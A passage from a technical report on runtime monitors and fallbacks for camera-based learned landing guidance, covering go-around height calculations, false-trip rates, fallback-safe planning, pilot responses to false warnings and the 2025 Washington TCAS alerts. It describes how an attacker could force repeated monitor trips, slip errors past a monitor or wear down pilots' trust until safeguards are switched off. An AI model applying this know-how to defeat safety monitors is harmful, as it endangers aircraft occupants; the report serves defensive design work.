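where *h*₀ is the height that must remain, *w* is the descent rate, and the three times are for detecting the problem, confirming it and switching to the climb. The last term is the height lost while the aircraft pulls up with vertical acceleration *a*.

Suppose detection takes 1 second and switching takes 2, including the time for the engines and controls to respond. The aircraft pulls up at 0.1 g and must stay above 50 feet. If the first sign of trouble appears at 200 feet and the monitor takes 3 seconds to confirm the alarm, the aircraft loses 12 feet during detection, 34 during confirmation, 23 during switching and 21 in the pull-up. It reaches its lowest point, about 110 feet, nearly 10 seconds after the first sign of trouble.

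Confirmation is necessary because single images are unreliable. If the check rejects 3.6% of good images, as Daedalean's apparently did, a camera taking six images a second produces a false rejection about every 5 seconds. Waiting for three bad images in a row takes only a third of a second, but, as in taxiing, successive images probably fail together. On an approach that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, the network's errors took between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds to become uncorrelated. If rejections behave in the same way, the monitor gets an independent look only about every 1.5 seconds. Over the 47 seconds of guidance, that gives these results:

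| Rejected looks in a row before a go-around | False go-arounds per approach | Lowest height for the first rejection | The same, at twice the descent rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 105 ft | 201 ft |
| 2 | 3.7% | 122 ft | 236 ft |
| 3 | 0.13% | 140 ft | 270 ft |
| 4 | 0.005% | 157 ft | 305 ft |

Requiring one more look before a go-around makes false go-arounds roughly 20 to 30 times rarer, but the aircraft drops another 17 feet in a normal descent while it waits. That trade is worthwhile for random errors. If the errors come from a marking that stays in view, waiting only delays the fallback, as it does in taxiing.

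The last column shows why waiting can be dangerous. If an adversarial error makes the aircraft descend twice as fast, it loses twice as much height during each second of waiting and four times as much, or 82 feet, during the pull-up. An alarm that starts at 200 feet is then too late even with no confirmation. The 50-foot margin is somewhat cautious because an aircraft that is properly lined up can touch the runway briefly and still climb away, but an aircraft with false guidance may not be over the runway.

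A monitor could act sooner by predicting where the aircraft is going. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose one that uses precomputed tables to find every position a drone could reach in the next 5 to 20 seconds. It would switch to a backup controller if any of these positions were unsafe. On an approach, the monitor would also have to distinguish a normal landing from a descent into the ground beside the runway. Its predictions start from the navigation system's position, so they would be wrong if an attack on the camera had made that position wrong.

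### What repeated go-arounds cost

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that designers who use the standard design with a monitor implicitly assume that losing a function matters less than getting a wrong output from it. A design with a backup that takes over the function protects against the loss. An aircraft on approach needs both kinds of protection, because losing the guidance is much better than following false guidance for the next few minutes, but the aircraft still has to land eventually.

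Each go-around uses fuel. Suppose an aircraft starts its approach with enough for 75 minutes. It must keep 30 minutes in reserve and would need 25 to reach another airport, which leaves 20 for further attempts. If a go-around and a new approach take 12 minutes, the aircraft can make one more attempt before it has to divert.

Go-arounds take up runway capacity and add to the workload of pilots and controllers. If a fraction *p* of approaches fail and every aircraft tries again until it lands, each landing takes 1/(1 − *p*) approaches on average. Suppose a runway can handle 36 approaches an hour and 30 aircraft arrive each hour. If more than one approach in six fails, those aircraft need more than 36 approaches an hour, and the queue grows until some of them divert. An attacker can therefore force diversions without stopping every landing.

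A second attempt is a good response to a random fault. If each approach independently has a 3.7% chance of ending in a false go-around, only about one aircraft in 700 will have two in a row. But if a marking on the runway caused the first go-around, it will probably cause another on the second approach, when the aircraft has less fuel.

### With a pilot, with a remote pilot and with neither

Balduzzi and colleagues rated how serious various failures would be with a pilot on board and in a fully autonomous aircraft. They include the autonomous case only as an example.

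| Failure | With a pilot | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, undetected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |
| False alarms from the monitor | Minor | Minor |

Without a pilot, the monitoring function needs level A assurance instead of level C. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the catastrophic cases require an independent monitor that cross-checks the guidance against other sensors.

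The "minor" ratings for false alarms depend on assumptions that an attacker can test. The rating with a pilot assumes a flight in daylight and good visibility, and the rating for the autonomous case assumes that "an alternate landing method exists". The ratings cover only a single false alarm, not a series of them at one runway.

A pilot on board can see the runway without relying on the camera. In the Florida tests, FAA pilots could still see a runway in the evening light when the system could not detect it. The display also draws the detected outline over the camera image, so a pilot can see whether it lies on the real runway. Pilots would lose these checks if the system's use were extended to fog or darkness. If the system disconnected at 200 feet in cloud, the pilot would not be able to see the runway, and the aircraft would need another source of guidance or an immediate climb. If the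 pilot took 5 seconds to understand the disconnect, the aircraft would descend another 57 feet, though actual response times have to be measured.

A remote pilot may have only the camera's view. The test camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure, so its evening images were darker than the scene people on board saw. A remote pilot might still recognise a marking that fools a network, but would also have to cope with delay or a lost connection. It therefore makes sense for the aircraft to start the climb automatically and for the remote pilot to decide what happens next, such as which runway to try.

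If there is neither kind of pilot, another component has to take control after a disconnect. The fallback has to cover everything from the climb to a completed landing, and the "alternate landing method" has to be equipment that works at that airport on that day.

### Choosing the next approach

The aircraft can fly the go-around climb without the camera, using its measured attitude, airspeed and height to follow a path that engineers have already checked for obstacles. If an attack has made the camera's images misleading, a go-around is therefore a much better fallback than continuing the landing with those images.

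The next landing is harder to protect. A radio-based instrument landing system or satellite guidance would avoid the camera, but small airports often lack an instrument landing system, and satellite signals are open to interference. The FAA project aimed partly to find out whether the camera system could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone falsifies its signal. AIN (2025) reports that Daedalean's system has since guided a Bell OH-58 helicopter without GPS by recognising features on the ground. Those flight tests, conducted with the avionics maker Moog, also covered landing guidance.

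The camera system is useful when only the satellite signal is false, but its monitor uses satellite data for a rough position check, so losing GPS also weakens the protection against a false image. If each system is the only backup for the other, an attacker who can interfere with both can leave the aircraft without reliable guidance from either.

Changing the runway after one unexplained trip is a simple precaution. It takes the aircraft away from any misleading marking or light near the first runway, and causes little disruption if the trip was random. A parallel runway may share the same surroundings, though, and at a single-runway airport the only alternative is to land in the opposite direction, perhaps with a tailwind. Changing the type of guidance is a stronger measure because it also helps when the fault is in the network or the camera. If monitors trip on several aircraft approaching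 the same runway, controllers could move later arrivals to another runway before they waste an approach.

The designer also has to decide when the network may resume control. If control returns as soon as an image passes, the system could switch back and forth rapidly close to the ground. A latched fallback, which keeps control once triggered, would turn short, harmless interruptions into go-arounds. In Florida, this would have happened on 2 of the 18 approaches, because of the two interruptions during abrupt turns. A sensible compromise is to let the network resume only while the aircraft is high enough to recover from another monitor trip. With three looks and the faster descent in the table, that means above 270 feet. Below that height, a trip should end the approach.

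### Keeping a way out

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a planner that changes normal flight so that a fallback is always available. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each time, the planner makes two plans. One pursues the task using the learned perception. The other uses only measurements that don't depend on that perception, and must end in a recovery set, the states in which a simple policy can keep the vehicle safe without the learned perception. Both plans must begin with the same command, so the vehicle can carry it out and still have a valid fallback if the monitor trips immediately afterwards.

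In one simulation, a drone tried to land using a camera that normally measured its position to within a few centimetres. The camera then began giving random positions up to 10 metres off. An ordinary planner crashed the drone, while the fallback-safe planner aborted the landing and flew away using only the drone's measured orientation and velocity.

In another simulation, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down and stayed within reach of the landing area on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. The drone came down on the road when it used a planner that looked for an escape only after the camera had failed.

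The planner needs a limit on the perception errors it will tolerate. A higher limit makes normal flight more cautious, while a lower one trips the monitor more often. Errors within the limit are harmless, even if an attacker causes them, and after a trip the size of the camera's error no longer matters. The system is vulnerable just before a trip, because the monitor must react no later than the first error that exceeds the limit. In the drone simulations, the monitor was designed to do this perfectly. An attacker who can produce an error above the limit without alerting the monitor can still cause a crash.

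This planner also never returns control to the network after an alarm. This prevents switching back and forth, but it means that every false alarm aborts the task.

On an approach, the method would stop the aircraft from descending below the point where it can still climb safely without the camera. But the recovery set has to be one the vehicle can stay in indefinitely. The simulated drone could do this by climbing forever, because the model ignored its battery. A real aircraft runs out of fuel, so its recovery has to end with a landing. The planner would have to keep enough fuel to reach a runway with guidance that doesn't depend on the camera, and not start another approach that would use up that reserve.

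## Pilots' responses to forced warnings in a simulator and at Washington in 2025

If a monitor's fallback is to hand control to a pilot, the design's safety depends on how pilots respond when the monitor trips without cause. The best evidence comes from warning systems already on airliners. These have no learned components, but each is a trusted monitor whose warning leads to a prescribed manoeuvre.

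The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio messages with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which only draws the crew's attention to the other aircraft. If the two get closer, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" that the crew must follow within seconds. The Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) sounds "Pull up!" when the aircraft is approaching terrain too fast, and pilots usually respond with a steep climb.

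These monitors guard against the pilot's errors, as in ASTM's ground collision example, but here the pilot also flies the recovery. A false warning that the pilot obeys is therefore a forced trip.

### Thirty pilots in a simulator

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how pilots responded to attacks on cockpit systems. They recruited 30 airline pilots who held an Airbus A320 rating or had held one in the past few years. Each pilot flew one practice flight and then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The attacks produced false terrain warnings, false collision advisories and a shifted glide path.

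The simulator ran on two gaming computers, and each pilot flew alone while the experimenter pressed buttons on request. Eight pilots felt heavily limited by this set-up and 18 somewhat limited, mainly because they had no second crew member and the controls were generic. The pilots also knew the study concerned cyber attacks, but not which systems would be attacked or when, so they probably suspected a false alarm sooner than a crew on an ordinary flight would. Every pilot met the attacks in the same order, so one attack may have influenced the response to the next.

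The terrain alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham. Twenty of the 30 pilots went around, and they described the choice as automatic. Their lowest height averaged 404 feet. At a normal descent rate of 700 feet a minute, that loss of height suggests they took roughly 4 to 8 seconds, including the time the aircraft needed to stop descending. This was quick, but they were responding to a loud alarm that pilots have practised for many times.

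The other ten landed with the alarm sounding. Seven of them had recognised it as false, and procedures allow a crew below 1,000 feet to disregard the alarm if they are certain of their position. Three pilots said they would have gone around in a real aircraft, which would raise the number who went around to 23.

Of the 20 pilots who made a second approach, 11 switched the system off before the alarm could sound again, eight landed despite the alarm, and one went around again and then switched the system off. The attack therefore forced 20 go-arounds on the first approach and one on the second, but more than half of that drop came from pilots switching off the safeguard.

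False collision advisories caused more trouble because they continued throughout the flight. The researchers tried to trigger ten alerts per flight with no real aircraft nearby. All but one of the pilots followed the resolution advisories for as long as the system issued them, which meant repeated steep climbs and descents. After an average of 4.5 resolution advisories, 26 pilots turned the system down, usually to a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions. By the end of the flight, 11 had switched it off and 15 had left it in that mode.

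Three of the four pilots who kept full alerts thought the alerts were false but considered it too risky to switch to the lesser mode. The fourth didn't know the simulator offered it. Six pilots made extra avoiding manoeuvres of their own, and two flew back to their departure airport. Pilots pointed out that no checklist covers false collision advisories, which helps explain why their responses varied so much.

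The third attack falsified guidance instead of a warning. An instrument landing system (ILS) transmits radio beams that an aircraft follows down to the runway. The researchers shifted the glide path's touchdown point about 2 kilometres along the runway, which put the aircraft 107 metres too high. The descent rate was normal and no alarm sounded. This resembles an adversarial error in a learned landing system where the pilot is the only monitor.

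Twenty-six pilots went around on the first approach. The other four also noticed that they were too high, but could see the runway well enough to correct the error and land. The go-arounds began at an average height of 930 feet, where pilots could compare the guidance with the lights beside the runway that show whether an approach is too high or too low. In fog, those lights would have come into view much later. Go-around heights varied more than after the terrain alarm, with a standard deviation of 236 feet compared with 51, because each pilot had to notice the discrepancy and decide what it meant.

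On later approaches, eight of the 26 pilots kept the ILS's lateral guidance and dropped only the glide path. Nine switched to satellite guidance, six flew visually, two had controllers guide them by radar, and one used a radio beacon.

After each flight, the researchers asked the pilots about the attack. The table gives the number who agreed, out of 30.

| Attack | Aircraft was less safe | At least some distrust of the system | Would respond the same way in a real aircraft |
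| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False terrain warnings | 14 | 29 | 27 |
| False collision advisories | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Shifted glide path | 19 | 23 | 28 |

The glide path attack cost the aircraft's own systems less trust because some pilots correctly concluded that the fault was on the ground.

### Disruption now, a disabled safeguard later

A false warning disrupts the flight immediately. A go-around takes fuel and time, and a steep climb can bring the aircraft close to others and set off collision warnings in their cockpits. Passengers and cabin crew who are out of their seats may be hurt. A diversion may cost the airline between £10,000 and £80,000, according to a British regulator's estimate that Smith and colleagues cite.

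The other harm comes later, when a real hazard appears while the safeguard is off. Smith and colleagues report that pilots switched off the attacked system in 38% of cases. This matches a total of 34 out of 90 flights: 12 in which pilots switched off the terrain system, 11 in which they switched off the collision system, and 11 in which they abandoned the ILS for satellite or radar guidance. Abandoning a landing aid is milder than disabling a warning system, but the figure is still 38% without the ILS flights (23 of 60). One passage in the paper says 18 pilots switched off the terrain system, but the count of pilots' actions supports 12.

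Of 20 pilots, 11 disabled the terrain alarm after hearing it once, roughly as the F-16 pilot had predicted when he said a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. With the collision system, pilots put up with several false advisories first. They may have been more patient because they must obey a resolution advisory and could not see that no other aircraft was nearby, whereas most of those who disabled the terrain system were confident of where they were.

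Switching off a system under attack may be reasonable. Some of the pilots said they get at most one resolution advisory a year. For a pilot who flies 700 hours a year, that makes the chance of a real advisory in a half-hour flight about 1 in 1,400. If an attacker adds ten false advisories to that flight, only about one advisory in 14,000 is real. Obeying the false ones means ten unnecessary manoeuvres, each with some risk, so ignoring any particular advisory is almost always the right choice. But the attack doesn't make a real collision course less dangerous, and the pilot can't tell a real advisory from a false one. One pilot compared the effect to "crying wolf".

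Smith and colleagues regard the terrain attack as more of a nuisance than a danger. That seems fair for an approach over flat land by pilots who knew their position, some of whom had flown into Birmingham before. The same decision would be much riskier among mountains at night. The study also measured trust only during each flight, so it can't show whether pilots more often switch the system back on before the next departure or stop believing its warnings. Pilots who stop believing them may lose the system's protection for years rather than minutes.

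### The false collision alerts at Washington

On 1 March 2025, crews landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington got false collision alerts. CBS News reviewed the controllers' radio recordings and counted at least 12 crews who reported alerts and three flights that went around between 6 and 10 a.m. (*Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts*). The FAA confirmed that no other aircraft had been in the area and that some crews had gone around (Matthews 2025, *The Washington Times*). One pilot told controllers, "We had to dive a little bit."

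These crews had good reason to take the TCAS alerts seriously, even though the aircraft they warned of didn't exist. About a month earlier, on 29 January, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided on the approach to the same airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Wise (2025), in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*, notes that TCAS had given the airliner a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the impact. TCAS is designed to silence further spoken warnings at low altitude, so the monitor had no coverage near the ground and did not prevent the collision.

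Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, found that the phantom intruder's signals included an altitude but no identity. Aireon could not tell from its data whether the source was airborne or on the ground. It also counted more than 5,000 resolution advisories worldwide in February 2025. The Washington alerts included ten, about 0.2% of a normal month's total, so they would barely have changed a worldwide rate. They stood out because they came so close together, and the false alarm rate that F3269 recommends can hide such a cluster.

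At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for improperly testing counter-drone equipment. He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS even though the FAA had warned both agencies against it. The acting head of the FAA, Chris Rocheleau, replied, "Yes, sir, that's correct", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied this, saying in a statement quoted in FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day.

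Two senior members of Congress gave more detail in a letter of 14 April (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2025). Citing an FAA briefing, they wrote that the agency's analysis of radio signals had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system within certain limits, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside them and without the required notice. The members reported ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds in the first week of March, and mentioned an internal investigation by the Department of Homeland Security.

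The Secret Service's denial and the FAA's finding could both be accurate, because the denial covers only testing. The letter includes a question about whether the Secret Service was testing the system or responding to a possible drone. Either way, this was interference, and there is no known evidence that anyone intended to trigger the alerts.

For a defender, the time it took to find the equipment may matter more than who was responsible for it. In *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, Shepardson (2026) reports that the FAA spent days looking for it, according to a source, before identifying it and correcting the problem. If it takes that long to find equipment belonging to another part of the same government, an attacker trying to stay hidden could probably continue for longer. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026),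 a summary by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in November 2026 that the FAA still had no tools to detect some kinds of radio interference as they happen and can investigate only after someone reports a problem.

Coordination between agencies also remained poor. After officials used a counter-drone laser near the Texas border without adequately consulting the FAA, Senator Maria Cantwell called the process "clearly broken" in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

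Controllers at Washington passed on what other crews had reported, a source of help that no simulator pilot had. One controller told an arriving flight that the alerts had been happening all morning and that nobody had seen anything except on TCAS. Such information helps a crew diagnose the problem quickly, but it also makes them less likely to believe the next alert, on an approach where a real helicopter had been in the way a month earlier.

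### False terrain warnings from satellite spoofing

Since 2024, pilots have regularly received false terrain warnings near conflict zones, where armed forces broadcast false satellite navigation signals to mislead drones and missiles. Most of these warnings are a side effect, and the senders may have no interest in airliners.

The simulator study imitated a false reading from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. Satellite spoofing affects a newer part of the terrain system, which detects terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of pilots' associations, explains that this part takes the aircraft's position directly from the satellite receiver. A spoofed position can therefore cause a false warning or suppress a necessary one.

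In March 2024, a "pull up!" alert sounded in an American Airlines Boeing 777 flying at 32,000 feet over Pakistan (Tong and Churchill, 2024, *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*). No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so a wrong map position alone can't explain the warning, and the false signals probably gave a wrong altitude too. A check against the aircraft's air-pressure altimeter could reject a warning like this, since the altimeter would have to be off by about 3,000 feet for the warning to be true. The check would be much less useful at 5,000 feet among hills, where the altimeter's reading can fit both a true warning and a false one.

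Airline records show that these are not isolated cases. In a presentation for Thai Airways, Treeriya reports spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights (18%) in 2024 and 2025. "Terrain, pull up" warnings made up 32% of the recorded effects. Of the occasions when satellite navigation was lost or falsified, 82% were in cruise, where crews can easily recognise a terrain warning as false, but about 14% were during descent, approach or landing, where ignoring a true warning could be fatal.

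The Aviation Herald reported that a Boeing 737-800 near Tel Aviv gave a "Pull Up!" warning on 27 July 2025, after both of its satellite receivers failed. CNN's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) described such warnings as increasingly common on routes near the Middle East, the Baltic and the Black Sea. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes advice that airlines should also prepare for people who would target them deliberately.

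In slides on satellite interference, the FAA says that a pilot must either ignore the alerts or complete the required checklists and fly the mandatory evasive manoeuvres. The spoken warnings can repeat, and the crew cannot mute them or turn them down. In some aircraft, the crew also cannot recognise a false satellite signal or stop using it.

Some crews' procedures allow them to switch off the warning system's look-ahead function, and the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), organised by the flight operations network OpsGroup, advises those crews to do so at cruise altitude. This is more measured than what the simulator pilots did, because it disables only the part that depends on satellite data, keeps the warnings based on the radio altimeter, and is done at a height where there is no terrain to hit. The crew must remember to turn the function back on before they descend.

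Turning the terrain system back on may not restore its protection. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup found that the system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once genuine satellite signals return. The group ranks this degraded protection as its greatest safety concern, and many of its members feared that decades of work to reduce collisions with terrain could be undone. It also calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and warns of a growing "normalization of risk", in which crews come to treat the warnings as routine. This suggests that the loss of trust Smith and colleagues measured over half an hour can also develop across the profession.

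According to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS* (2026), the European Space Agency's JASPER project is developing a tool that would recognise suspicious satellite signals and display a warning in the cockpit. A crew who knew that the satellite position was false would have a much better reason to disregard a terrain warning at 32,000 feet. But the tool would itself be a monitor, and a false warning from it could lead a crew to stop using good satellite guidance or to disbelieve a true terrain alert.

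### From a warning to a disconnect

Ten pilots in the simulator ignored the false terrain alarm and landed. A pilot can't ignore a trip that disconnects a learned system, because the system has already stopped flying the aircraft. Even a pilot who knows that the trip was false has to take over. In clear weather the pilot may still land by hand. In cloud the pilot will probably have to go around, and disregarding the next alarm won't prevent another go-around.

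When a crew disables TCAS, a trained pilot is still flying. But if a learned landing system had separate switches for the network and the monitor, a pilot tired of repeated trips might turn off the monitor and leave the network in control. An attacker who first forces trips could then cause a missed detection without having to deceive the monitor. The designer can prevent this by making the network unavailable whenever the monitor is off, a restriction that F3269's coverage rule also implies.

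The lesser alert mode of TCAS suggests a compromise in which the monitor warns the pilot but no longer disconnects the network. This could be reasonable in daylight, when the pilot can compare the guidance with the runway. It would be a poor choice in fog, because the pilot would have no other evidence for deciding whether to believe the network or the monitor.

Pilots did better when they could work out what had failed. The eight who concluded that only the glide path was wrong used the rest of the ILS to land. A learned system should therefore show the pilot why it disconnected. A message such as "Camera and satellite positions differ by 40 metres" is more useful than a tone and a red light. But when there are only two measurements, the message shouldn't identify one as wrong, because the monitor can't determine which it is, and an attacker could use such a message to steer the pilot towards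 the false measurement.

Pilots responded to the terrain alarm in 4 to 8 seconds, but they would probably take longer to respond to a disconnect. Airlines drill the terrain response until it is automatic, while a disconnect requires the pilot to work out what the aircraft is doing and then fly it. Training could narrow the gap, and 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for attacks would be valuable. But some of them warned that careless training could teach pilots to distrust or ignore their systems.

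The terrain system's faults after spoofing suggest that a monitor may still be wrong once an attack has ended, as the Collins satellite monitor was after a bad reset. The system should therefore compare the monitor's position estimate with a fresh, independent measurement before it offers the network to the pilot again.

At Washington, each of the dozen or so affected flights had its own crew. In a future operation, one remote pilot might supervise five aircraft arriving at the same airport. If each aircraft has an independent 0.13% chance of a false trip per approach, two or more will trip in the same round of approaches only about once in 60,000 rounds. But a single transmitter or marking near the runway could trip all five within a few minutes, and the pilot would have to take over every one.
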